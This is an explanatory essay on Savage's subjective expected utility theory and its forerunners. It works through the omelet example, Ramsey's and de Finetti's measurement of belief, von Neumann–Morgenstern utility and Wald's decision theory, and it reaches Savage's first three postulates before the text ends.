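# Subjective expected utility and Savage's axioms: the economic case for rational choice under uncertainty

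## What the theory says and the terms it uses

Subjective expected utility is a theory of rational choice for people who do not know how things will turn out. A person who fits the theory has a probability for every way the facts could be and a number, called a utility, for every result her choice could have. She chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage put the theory into its standard form in 1954. He laid down seven postulates about preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as though she had these probabilities and utilities, so he did not need to assume that people have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) ranks Savage's theory as the best-known normative theory of choice under uncertainty, especially in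 economics ("normative" means that it concerns how people ought to choose).

### An omelet and a doubtful egg

Savage (1972) introduced much of his vocabulary with a breakfast problem in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the revised edition of his 1954 book. A cook takes over when five good eggs are already in a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside the bowl, and she must either use it or waste it. She can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away without inspecting it.

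| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, and five good eggs lost |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, and one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

Each column is a *state*, a description of how the uncertain facts could turn out that leaves out nothing relevant to the choice. Exactly one state is true, and the cook does not know which. Two states are enough here because she is unsure about only one egg. If she were unsure about all twelve eggs in a carton, she would need 2¹² = 4,096 states, one for each combination of good and rotten. An *event* is a set of states. "Exactly one egg in the carton is rotten" is an event containing 12 of the 4,096 states, and "at least one is rotten" contains all but one.

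The six entries in the table are *consequences*. Savage used the word for anything that may happen to the person, and his examples included money, health, the well-being of others and the will of God. So the theory doesn't require people to be selfish or to care about money. It applies as well to a cook who only wants her guests to get breakfast as it does to a greedy one.

An *act* is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state, shown as a row of the table. If f is the act of breaking the egg into the bowl, then f(good) is a six-egg omelet and f(rotten) is no omelet and five lost eggs. Savage treated two acts with the same consequences in every state as the same act. Anything the cook dislikes about performing an act, such as the washing-up, must therefore go into the table as part of a consequence, or it is left out of the problem.

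Savage answered two objections that the scheme is too simple for real decisions. The first is that the cook may not know what her acts would lead to even if she knew the condition of the egg. She may not know, for instance, whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. The table then needs four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. The second is that one decision may lead to another, since a cook who ruins the omelet still has to decide what to eat. An act can therefore be a whole plan, and the table should replace "break into bowl" with one row for breaking the egg and having toast if the omelet is ruined, another for breaking it and taking the family to a restaurant in that case, and so on.

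The last element is the person's *preference relation*, her ranking of the acts. We write f ≽ g when f is at least as good to her as g. She strictly prefers f to g if f ≽ g holds but g ≽ f does not, and she is indifferent if both hold. Savage wanted to tie this ranking to choice rather than introspection, so that, roughly, she prefers f to g if she would take f when offered only those two acts. He admitted that the test was imperfect, since someone with no preference still has to pick something. One remedy he considered was to add a tiny bonus to one of the acts, on the assumption that an indifferent person will choose whichever act carries it, but the tester must already know what counts as a tiny bonus for her. Preference can also be understood, without changing the arithmetic, as a judgment about which option is better, a judgment that explains the choice. Most philosophers understand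 it this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### The formula, worked once

Write P(s) for the person's probability that s is the true state, and u(x) for the utility of a consequence x. No probability is below zero, and together they add up to 1. The theory then comes down to one line:

f ≽ g exactly when Σ P(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s)u(g(s)),

where the sums run over all the states. Each side is the *expected utility* of an act. To compute it, take a state, find the consequence that the act gives there, multiply the utility of that consequence by the probability of the state, and add up the products.

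Suppose the cook assigns a utility of 10 to a six-egg omelet, 0 to losing the whole breakfast, and intermediate values to the other outcomes. Let p be her probability that the egg is good, so 1 − p is her probability that it is rotten.

| Act | Utility if good | Utility if rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Break into saucer | 9 | 7 | 9p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 2p |
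| Throw away | 7 | 8 | 7p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − p |

At p = 0.9 the three acts have expected utilities of 9, 8.8 and 7.1, so the bowl is best. At p = 0.8 they have expected utilities of 8, 8.6 and 7.2, so the saucer is best. The bowl and the saucer are equally good when 10p = 7 + 2p, which gives p = 7/8. The utility differences give the same figure. Using the saucer instead of the bowl lowers her utility by 1 if the egg is good and raises it by 7 if the egg is rotten, so the bowl is better only when a good egg is more than seven times as likely as a rotten one. The best act changes again at p = 1/3, where 7 + 2p = 8 − p. Below that, throwing the egg away is best, because the egg is so likely to be rotten that inspecting it is not worth dirtying a saucer.

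At exactly 7/8, the bowl and the saucer have equal expected utility. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study that uses the theory as its reference standard, treats every act with the highest expected utility as admissible. The standard does not determine which of these acts to choose.

Only the ratios between *differences* in utility matter. Multiplying all six utilities by 10 and adding 50 leaves both switches where they were, because using the saucer now lowers utility by 10 if the egg is good and raises it by 70 if it is rotten, which is still a ratio of one to seven. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, so "a six-egg omelet is worth 10 to her" means nothing by itself. Without further assumptions, the numbers also can't show that the omelet is worth more to her than to her neighbor.

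### Choosing "as if"

A *representation theorem* starts from a person's ranking of acts, rather than from probabilities and utilities as above. It is a proof that if the person's preferences over acts meet certain conditions, the formula reproduces those preferences exactly for some probability P and utility u. The conditions concern only the ranking, so the theorem doesn't require assuming at the outset that beliefs or desires come in measurable amounts. In Savage's theorem, the conditions are his seven postulates. If the preferences satisfy them, there is only one such P, and only one such u once its zero and unit are fixed.

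Inferring both a person's probabilities and her utilities requires a great many preferences. If the cook breaks the egg into the bowl, she may be nearly sure that it is good, or she may think the odds are even and hate washing saucers. A choice between a dollar if the egg is good and a dollar if it is rotten would show which she thinks more likely, provided that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases. Savage therefore assumed that a person ranks every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts she cannot perform. With two states and six consequences, there are 6 × 6 = 36 acts, of which the cook can perform three. Even then, two states are too few to determine an exact probability. The theorem needs a set of states that can be divided as finely as one likes, for instance by including the results of a long run of coin tosses.

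A person who satisfies the postulates chooses *as if* she had P and u, but she need not work through anything like the formula in her head. Another reference article, also titled *Decision Theory*, presents expected utility maximization as a way of assessing the results of whatever procedure a person uses, not as a procedure itself; she need not even have the concept. For example, a cook might always use the saucer because her grandmother did. With the utilities above, she does what the formula recommends for any p between 1/3 and 7/8.

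P and u may also fail to match a person's actual beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that someone's preferences could satisfy all the postulates and yet have little connection with what she believes, and that a different formula might fit both the same preferences and her psychology better. For example, we could replace the cook's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with their squares, 0.81 and 0.01. These are not probabilities, because they don't add up to 1, but if she takes their square roots before multiplying by the utilities, she will rank every act just as before. So P is unique only if we assume the expected utility formula. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, still favor the ordinary reading, on which P and u describe the beliefs and desires behind the preferences, because they think it is the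 best explanation of those preferences.

Economists tend to be less interested in whether the theory's probabilities and utilities are psychologically real. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, found that philosophers typically think they are, while economists regard them as mere representations of preferences. Okasha agreed with the philosophers when the theory is used to describe people, but argued that using it normatively requires the economists' interpretation.

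### A prediction, or a test of one's own consistency

Savage offered two readings of his postulates. Part of the first postulate, for example, rules out circular preferences, such as preferring f to g, g to h, and h to f. It can be read *empirically*, as a prediction that people (or animals) will not have such preferences, or *normatively*, as a criterion a person can use to detect inconsistency in her own.

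Savage explained the difference by comparing his theory to logic. As psychology, logic is a rough but serviceable theory, since people who believe certain propositions usually believe what plainly follows from them. It is false in detail, because anyone who believed everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. People still use logic, mainly to find contradictions among their beliefs and to derive new beliefs from old ones. Savage wanted his postulates for similar purposes, "to police my own decisions for consistency" and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. He expected people to depart from the postulates, sometimes flagrantly, and classed these departures with mistakes in logic.

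The claim about rationality rests on the normative reading, which affects what counts as evidence against it. If most people in an experiment violate a postulate, that is direct evidence against the prediction, but it counts against the standard only if people who understand the postulate and see that they violated it stand by their choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* makes the same distinction about prospect theory, the account by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people actually choose. Scoring decisions against prospect theory would measure their fit to observed behavior rather than their quality.

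*Decision Theory* sets out the normative argument in three steps: state the postulates, argue that rationality requires them, and prove that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximizing expected utility. The third step is a mathematical proof, so nearly all the philosophical questions concern the second, and the conclusion depends on whether rationality requires the postulates. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), a paper in economic theory, states in this conditional form that anyone who accepts Savage's axioms ought to act as if she held one well-defined belief.

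Savage offered surprisingly little support for the middle step at this point in the book. He imagined someone who seldom makes a mistake in logic, flouts the postulates, and explains that she would rather follow her own taste than a theory he had concocted. He did not see how he could refute her, so he reported his own experience. When he found that his preferences formed a circle, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction among his beliefs. When he looked at the three preferences side by side, he found that he no longer held at least one of them. This answer is candid, but it rests on his own testimony, and someone who looked again and still held all three preferences could offer the same kind of testimony against him.

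The standard also concerns only how preferences fit together and says almost nothing about which beliefs to start from. An *objective probability* is one that evidence, symmetry or logic fixes, so that all reasonable people would share it, such as the one-half chance that a fair coin lands heads. A *subjective probability* is a person's own degree of confidence, which only consistency constrains, such as the chance she gives a president of winning re-election. In *On rereading Savage*, Pawitan and Lee (2021) use a coin and an election to illustrate their point that Savage's system does not distinguish between the two kinds and uses the same P for both. The postulates do not settle the old dispute over whether anything beyond consistency should narrow the choice of P. Two cooks with the utilities above may look at the same egg and put the probability that it is good at 0.9 and 0.8. If the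 first then breaks it into the bowl and the second uses a saucer, neither has made a mistake by Savage's standard.

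## Probability and utility before Savage, 1921 to 1953

Most of the parts of Savage's theory existed before he put them together. By 1950, researchers could measure a person's degrees of belief from her preferences, derive a utility scale from her choices among gambles with known chances, and treat a statistical test as a decision. Each method relied on an assumption that Savage wanted to derive. He also had to answer two economists who had argued in 1921 that much of the uncertainty people face has no numerical measure.

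### Chances without numbers

The American economist Frank Knight (1921) asked in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* why firms earn profits when competition ought to push prices down to costs. He answered that firms face some things they cannot put odds on. He reserved the word "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can measure the probabilities, and distinguished it from risk.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight separated chances that one can calculate, such as the chance of a six on a perfect die, from chances that one can find only by counting cases, such as the chance of a fire. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but the share that bursts is practically constant, so the maker can treat the loss as a cost and include it in the price. Similarly, a building owner can't predict a fire, but an insurer who covers enough buildings can predict the total damage and charge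 for it. For many business hazards, neither calculation nor counting works, because there is no group of similar cases to count.

Suppose a man has to bet on the next draw from an urn of red and black balls and knows nothing about the proportions. Knight conceded that the man would have to act as if the chances were equal, though this is not the same as knowing that they are. Savage later treated a probability as whatever number fits a person's choices, and in that sense the man does have a probability of one half for each color. No one could tell from his bet on a single draw whether that probability comes from knowledge or ignorance.

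In *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, the British economist John Maynard Keynes argued instead that a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, so people with the same evidence ought to have the same degree of belief (a forerunner of later arguments for objective priors). But he thought that most of these relations have no numerical value and that some cannot be compared with each other.

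Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge mathematician, doubted in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that logical relations of probability exist between propositions. He said he did not perceive them and suspected that nobody else did, since people agree so little about particular cases. People do agree that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, but they can't say exactly what evidence that judgment rests on. If probability were a logical relation, the simplest propositions should give the clearest cases, yet nobody claims to know what probability "this is red" gives to "that is blue".

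Keynes wrote in 1933 that he yielded to Ramsey, but scholars still dispute how much he conceded. *Ramsey and Keynes revisited* (Gerrard, 2023) surveys their interpretations. In one, Keynes came to accept that probabilities are subjective degrees of belief. In another, he granted only that Ramsey's results follow from Ramsey's axioms, without accepting the axioms themselves. In a third, he gave up the idea that probabilities are logical relations but kept non-numerical probabilities.

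### Measuring belief by choice

Ramsey proposed to measure a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He did not think that feelings of conviction would do, because people feel practically nothing about the things they take most for granted. He gave the example of a traveler at a crossroads who thinks she knows the right road, but sees someone across the fields whom she could ask. The surer she is, the less far she will walk to check. If d is the longest distance she would go, her degree of belief is

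p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w),

where f(d) is the disadvantage of walking that far, r the value of reaching the right place and w the value of reaching the wrong one. If the right destination is worth 8 units more than the wrong one and the longest walk she would accept costs her 2, then p = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

This calculation requires the values r and w, but her choices reflect her beliefs and her values at once. Ramsey got around this problem by finding one belief whose strength he could establish without knowing any values, then using it to measure them.

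That belief has to concern something she doesn't care about for its own sake. Ramsey called a proposition *ethically neutral* if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally good to the person. The proposition that a coin lands heads should usually be ethically neutral. The proposition that Savage's doubtful egg is rotten is not, because the cook would rather throw away a rotten egg than a good one, even if she eats the same five-egg omelet either way.

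Suppose she prefers outcome A to outcome B and is offered a choice between "A if heads, B if tails" and "B if heads, A if tails". She would want A on whichever side she thought more likely, so if she is indifferent between the two options, she believes in heads to degree one half.

The coin can then compare differences in value. Suppose she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". Using the letters for the values of the outcomes as well, we have

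½A + ½D = ½B + ½C, and therefore A − B = C − D.

So A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. Ramsey listed eight axioms under which such comparisons give every outcome a number, fixed once someone has chosen a zero and a unit.

To build the scale from the cook's breakfasts, we can assign 10 to the six-egg omelet and 0 to no breakfast. If she is indifferent between pancakes for certain and a coin toss between the omelet and no breakfast, pancakes are worth 5. If she is indifferent between waffles for certain and a coin toss between the omelet and pancakes, waffles are worth 7.5. Further tosses can divide the scale as finely as she can discriminate.

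With the values in hand, any other belief can be read from a single indifference. If she is indifferent between α for certain and the option "β if q is true, γ if q is false", her degree of belief in q is

(α − γ)/(β − γ).

The proposition q no longer has to be ethically neutral, provided that β includes the truth of q and γ its falsity. Suppose the cook is indifferent between having waffles and breaking the sixth egg into the bowl, which gives her the omelet if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten. With utilities of 7.5 for waffles, 10 for the omelet and 0 for nothing, her degree of belief that the egg is good is (7.5 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.75.

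Ramsey defined conditional degrees of belief in a similar way, through options that take effect only if some further proposition is true. He then proved that degrees of belief measured this way obey the laws of probability. For example, the degrees of belief in q and in not-q add up to 1, and the degree of belief in "p and q" equals the degree of belief in p times the degree of belief in q given p. Someone whose degrees of belief broke these laws would make choices that depended on how the options were described. The laws do not determine a person's initial beliefs. As far as formal logic goes, a man may start with any expectations he likes about the color of a ball drawn from an urn, provided they are consistent. Ramsey did not think consistency was enough, because we also want our beliefs to agree with the facts. He left that to a separate "logic of truth", which deals with induction.

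Ramsey derived both probability and utility from preferences alone nearly thirty years before Savage, but he left only a sketch. He said he had not worked out the mathematical logic in detail because that would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two. He also did not address infinitely many alternatives.

Ramsey's reliance on ethically neutral propositions is a more serious weakness. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, points out that Ramsey's definition of them depends on logical atomism, a disputed doctrine on which all propositions are built from simple, independent ones. Under some other definitions, there are good reasons to think that no ethically neutral propositions exist. Elliott does not think these problems defeat Ramsey's approach, and proves new theorems in the same style that do not rely on ethically neutral propositions.

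Another difficulty is that Ramsey imagined an experimenter who convinces the subject that he has the power of the Almighty and can deliver whole possible worlds. Believing this would presumably change many of her other opinions. Ramsey himself had objected to ordinary bets because offering one may alter a person's opinion. One reply that Elliott discusses is to ask the subject to choose as if the options were available, without trying to persuade her that they are.

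### Prices that guarantee a loss

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached subjective probability independently of Ramsey. His foundation, published in French in *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937), is simpler and needs only bets for money. A person names the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Her prices are *coherent* if no finite collection of such trades guarantees her a loss. De Finetti showed that her prices are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of finite probability: no price is below zero, a ticket on a certain event costs $1, and a ticket on "A or B", where A and B cannot both happen, costs as much as the tickets on A and B together.

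Suppose someone prices rain tomorrow at 0.6 and no rain also at 0.6. A bookmaker sells her two tickets for $60 each, one that pays $100 if it rains and one that pays $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays, so she spends $120, gets $100 back, and loses $20 whether or not it rains.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, price $60 | +$40 | −$60 |
| Ticket on no rain, price $60 | −$60 | +$40 |
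| Total | −$20 | −$20 |

A set of bets like this is called a *Dutch book*. If she had priced both at 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her for $80 and collected $100, and she would again have lost $20. The argument is related to the money pump, which exploits preferences instead of prices.

The other half of the theorem has a short proof. If her prices obey the laws of probability, we can use them as probabilities to calculate the average gain from each trade. Each ticket then costs what it pays on average, so each trade, and any collection of trades, has an average gain of zero. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative average gain, so no such collection can exist.

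Someone who must be willing to both buy and sell at the price she names has a reason to name the price she thinks is fair. Pawitan and Lee compare this to dividing a cake by letting one child cut and the other choose. John, who gives an event a probability of 0.25, names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and Patrick then decides which of them buys it. If John names $10, Patrick may make him sell for $10 something he thinks is worth $25. If he names $40, he may have to buy it for more than he thinks it is worth, so he can avoid both risks only by naming $25.

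But this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to John whether he is winning or losing. Savage complained that de Finetti's betting method must suppose either that the stakes are infinitesimal or that utility is linear in money, so that each extra dollar adds the same amount. It is easy to see what goes wrong otherwise. Let a woman have $100 and a utility equal to the square root of her wealth, and let her think rain exactly as likely as not. The most she will pay for a ticket worth $100 if it rains is $43.75, because

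½√(200 − 43.75) + ½√(100 − 43.75) = ½(12.5) + ½(7.5) = 10 = √100.

She would sell such a ticket for no less than $56.25. An observer who took either price as her probability would get 0.44 or 0.56 instead of 0.5. If the ticket pays only $1, her buying and selling prices are both within a tenth of a cent of 50 cents, so tiny stakes remove most of the error. Ramsey had also seen the problem with tiny stakes, which is that people can't be bothered with them.

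De Finetti also had an approach without bets, which started from a person's judgment that one event is more probable than another. Savage found this approach too remote from decisions. He wanted to derive the judgment from the person's choices, regardless of how much she valued money.

### Utility from known chances

A separate line of work took the probabilities as given and tried to find the utilities. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a pauper with a lottery ticket that had equal chances of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but the pauper could reasonably sell it for 9,000. As Savage recounts, Bernoulli concluded that people maximize the average of what he called moral worth, and that an extra ducat adds less moral worth the richer a person is. Bernoulli did not explain why people should maximize an average.

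Economists later dropped the idea that utility has a measurable size. If a person chooses only among certain outcomes, numbering three meals 1, 2 and 3 predicts the same choices as numbering them 1, 2 and 100. The two numberings can predict different choices when gambles are included, because a coin toss between the best and worst meals has an expected utility of 2 on the first and 50.5 on the second. Someone who prefers the middle meal to the toss can't have the second set of utilities.

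The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made this precise in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which they published in 1944 and reissued in 1947 with a proof of the utility theorem. They considered *lotteries*, which give stated outcomes with known probabilities. Write aL + (1 − a)N for a lottery that leads to lottery L with probability a and otherwise to N. In the form now usual there are three axioms:

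- *Ordering*: the person can rank any two lotteries, ties allowed, and if she ranks L at least as high as M and M at least as high as N, she ranks L at least as high as N.
- *Continuity*: if she strictly prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture of them is worse than M.
- *Independence*: she ranks L at least as high as M exactly when she ranks aL + (1 − a)N at least as high as aM + (1 − a)N, for every lottery N and every probability a above zero.

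Her preferences satisfy all three exactly when there is a utility u such that she ranks lotteries by Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), the average utility of their outcomes. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary.

The proof is easiest to follow when there is a best outcome and a worst one. For each outcome x, continuity yields a probability u(x) such that she is indifferent between x and a lottery that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. Suppose u(x) = 0.7 and u(y) = 0.2. By independence, she can replace x and y with these lotteries wherever they occur, so an even chance of x or y is as good to her as a ½(0.7) + ½(0.2) = 0.45 chance of the best outcome. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

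Under the continuity axiom, someone who prefers $1,000 to $10, and $10 to dying, must accept some chance of death, if it is small enough, to get $1,000 instead of $10. People take such risks for less when they cross busy streets, even though the requirement sounds monstrous.

Independence rules out formulas other than expected utility. Before 1944 some economists had asked why a person shouldn't also care about the spread of the possible results, or anything else about their distribution. Savage answered that she can't if she accepts the axioms, except insofar as her utilities already reflect it. Someone who cares about the spread for its own sake can still reply that this is a reason to reject independence. Pawitan and Lee note that when the probabilities are known, independence is equivalent to Savage's second postulate, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, roughly, a choice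 between two acts should not depend on states in which both have the same consequence.

According to Zappia's *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem made expected utility the standard account of rational choice in economics. But the theorem starts from lotteries with known probabilities, as in roulette, and someone deciding whether to open a restaurant doesn't know the probabilities. De Finetti could derive probabilities if he took the value of money for granted, while von Neumann and Morgenstern could derive utilities if the probabilities were given. Combining the two approaches would not have been enough for Savage, who wanted to assume neither probabilities nor utilities.

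### Statistics as a kind of decision

Savage set out to solve a problem in statistics. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, did the most to shape that problem, and from 1939 he treated statistical inference as a choice of what to do. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, describes how the war gave this idea a practical use. Early in 1943 a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained that standard tests of naval shells used far too many rounds, when an experienced officer could often see much sooner which firing method was better. Wald responded with a sequential test, in which the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or fires again after each round, so the number of rounds depends on the results.

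Wald's general theory has four elements: the available actions, the possible states of the world, an experiment whose results depend on the true state, and a *loss function* that measures how bad each action is in each state. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible result of the experiment. Its *risk* in a state is its average loss if that state is true.

Suppose the Navy must accept or reject a batch of shells. Either mistake has a loss of 10, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. An inspector can fire one shell, which goes off with probability 0.8 if the batch is good and 0.2 if it is bad.

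| Decision rule | Risk if good | Risk if bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without testing | 0 | 10 |
| Reject without testing | 10 | 0 |
| Accept if the shell goes off, otherwise reject | 2 | 2 |
| Reject if the shell goes off, otherwise accept | 8 | 8 |

The last rule is foolish, because following the test has a lower risk in both states. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. The last rule is therefore inadmissible, but the other three are all admissible. To choose among them, Wald tentatively proposed the *minimax* rule, which makes the greatest risk as small as possible. Here that means following the test, whose greatest risk is 2.

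If the inspector had a prior probability p that the batch was good, he could choose the rule with the lowest average risk, called a *Bayes rule*. The average risk is 10(1 − p) for accepting without a test, 10p for rejecting without a test, and 2 for following the test. So he should accept without a test if p is above 0.8, reject without a test if it is below 0.2, and follow the test if it is between those values. Unlike the foolish rule, each of the three admissible rules in the table is best for some prior.

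Wald proved in 1947 that this pattern is general. Under certain mathematical conditions, his *complete class theorem* guarantees that for any decision rule that is not a Bayes rule, there is a Bayes rule with no greater risk in any state. A statistician who refuses to use priors therefore loses nothing by using only rules that someone with a prior would choose. But Wald did not conclude that statisticians ought to have priors. Giocoli stresses that he treated them as mathematical tools and denied that his results assumed any actual prior.

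Wald fell back on the minimax rule when a prior was missing or unknown, but Savage found cases in which its recommendations are bizarre. One was an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The rule minimizes the greatest possible loss, where loss is measured against the best choice in each state. Here that means tossing a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet. Savage expected his readers in 1954 to consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment, but the rule takes no account of that opinion. He did think the rule reasonable when the greatest loss it allows is small, as it often is after a cheap and informative observation.

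Savage had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald. According to Giocoli, he had set out his plan by 1949, in the abstract of a talk to the Econometric Society. If statistics is about action, it needs an account of rational action, and Savage thought that statisticians' habit of treating only long-run frequencies as probabilities was an obstacle. De Finetti's theory had the kind of probability Savage wanted but, unlike Wald's, gave statisticians no reason to randomize, as they do when they draw a random sample. Savage called both theories incomplete and looked forward to their unification.

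Savage didn't abandon the minimax rule at once. In a 1951 review of Wald's last book, he suggested that it suited groups whose members have to act together but disagree about the probabilities. An individual didn't need it, since she could use her own probabilities. He also extended Wald's problem beyond statistics, using the example of whether to carry an umbrella, and described it in terms of acts, states and consequences.

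Savage intended the first seven chapters of his 1954 book to establish personal probability and utility, and the rest to use them to justify the methods that frequentist statisticians already used. In the preface to the later edition, he admitted that the second part had failed because one method after another turned out to lack this justification. Economists took up the theory in the first part.

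## Savage's seven postulates and the problems he meant them for

Savage introduced his postulates, P1 to P7, one at a time over several chapters, usually with a brief story to make it hard to reject each one.

If B is an event and f and h are acts, fBh is the act that gives what f gives if B happens and what h gives if it doesn't. The letter x stands for a consequence and also for the *constant act* that gives x in every state, and likewise for y.

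### P1: ranking every pair of acts

P1 has two parts:

- *Completeness*: for any acts f and g, f ≽ g or g ≽ f.
- *Transitivity*: if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.

Under P1, a cook who likes the bowl at least as much as the saucer, and the saucer at least as much as throwing the egg away, must like the bowl at least as much as throwing the egg away. P1 guarantees a best act in any finite set, but not in every infinite set. Savage showed this by asking which income you would choose if you could have any amount below $100,000 a year.

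Savage defended transitivity mainly by reporting that he felt "uncomfortable" when he found a circle among his own preferences. He treated completeness as almost a consequence of what "prefer" means. Nobody can prefer f to g and also g to f, so at least one of these preferences is missing, and he counted a missing preference for g over f as f ≽ g. This turns every absence of preference into indifference. But someone who can't choose between becoming a surgeon and becoming a violinist probably still can't choose if the surgeon's salary goes up by $10, whereas an indifferent person should then choose surgery. Savage was tempted to let some acts be incomparable. He guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question. Theorists of incomplete preferences later undertook one.

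Even a complete ranking can be hard to observe. If a hot man chooses a swim over a shower or a beer, you can't then learn which of the other two he prefers by offering him one of them, because he would be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. W. Allen Wallis, the chairman of Savage's department, suggested having the man rank all three. The experimenter then draws two at random and gives him whichever he ranked higher, so he has a reason to rank them in his true order of preference.

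### P2: the businessman and the election

A businessman is thinking of buying a property and believes that the outcome of the next presidential election will affect its value. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was. So he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*, and thought that no other principle of decision outside logic, except possibly P1, was so readily accepted.

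He couldn't use it as a postulate as it stood. It concerns what someone would prefer if he *knew* something, and the theory has no term for knowledge, only preferences over acts. So he looked for a substitute. If you know that B has happened, it shouldn't matter what f and g would have given otherwise. We can therefore alter both acts so that they give the same consequences outside B, and define "f ≽ g given B" to mean that fBh ≽ gBh. This definition works only if it makes no difference which h we use, and P2 is the requirement that it makes none:

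fBh ≽ gBh exactly when fBh′ ≽ gBh′.

Suppose three horses are running, and B is the event that horse 1 or horse 2 wins.

| Ticket | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| On horse 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On horse 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On horses 1 and 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On horses 2 and 3 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The first two tickets pay the same if horse 3 wins, and so do the last two. Someone who prefers the first ticket to the second must therefore prefer the third to the fourth. In the expected utility formula, the last column adds the same amount to both sides of each comparison and cancels. (Daniel Ellsberg's bets, on which many people violate P2, have this layout with colored balls in place of horses.)

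We can use P2 to prove the businessman's conclusion. Let f be buying, g not buying, and B a Republican win. If f ≽ g given B, then f ≽ gBf, because f and gBf differ only if the Republican wins. If f ≽ g given a Democratic win, then gBf ≽ g, because those acts differ only if the Democrat wins. By transitivity, f ≽ g.

P2 also gives a meaning to "practically impossible". B is a *null event* for a person if she is indifferent between any two acts given B. If horse 3 died this morning, its winning is presumably a null event for her, so she won't care what is in the last column.

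Savage used P2 to treat later choices as part of a single plan. Suppose a woman will learn whether B has happened and then pick f or g. She has four plans: f in either case, g in either case, f after B and g otherwise, or the reverse. P2 implies that some best plan has her pick f after B exactly when f ≽ g given B, so she can decide what to do after B without considering what she would do otherwise. This concerns only what she should plan now, and leaves open whether she will still want to carry out the plan once she learns whether B has happened.

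### P3: what counts as a consequence

P3 requires that learning an event never changes the ranking of two consequences. For any event B that isn't null,

x ≽ y exactly when xBh ≽ yBh.

Savage himself raised an apparent counterexample to P3. A man going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. He prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic would not be near water. If having the bathing suit and having the racket count as consequences, his preferences violate P3.

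Savage replied that the bathing suit and the racket are not consequences. Buying the bathing suit is an act, and its consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends. One consequence of buying the racket is sitting on a shadeless beach and twiddling it while everyone else swims. Savage thought that if we carry this analysis far enough, no event will reverse a preference between consequences.

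The reply works, but it makes P3 partly a rule for describing problems. Whenever someone seems to violate it, we can look for a finer description of what she gets. The reply also creates a problem, because the theory requires people to rank constant acts, and the constant act for "a refreshing swim with friends" has to provide the swim even when the picnic is in a desert. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, a later reworking of Savage's system, makes constant acts one of its main concerns.

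Savage could have used a dominance condition instead of P3. It applies when the states can be divided into finitely many events so that acts f and g each give a single consequence throughout each event. If f's consequence is at least as good as g's in every event, then f ≽ g, and if it is also better in some event that isn't null, the agent strictly prefers f. Savage regarded the choice between this condition and P3 as a matter of taste. Statisticians already accepted the condition, largely through Wald's work on admissibility. Savage suspected that they liked it because, under it, people who agree about which consequences are better must also agree about some acts, however different their probabilities are.

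Economists now usually use "the sure-thing principle" to mean P2 alone. Savage used it more loosely, to motivate P2, P3 and later P7. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) worked out how the principle relates to P2 and P3. They show that, given P1, P3 is equivalent to the dominance condition above, even without P2. And P2 is equivalent to a similar condition about partial news: if f ≽ g given each event in a division of the states, then f ≽ g, and if she strictly prefers f given one of them, she strictly prefers f overall.

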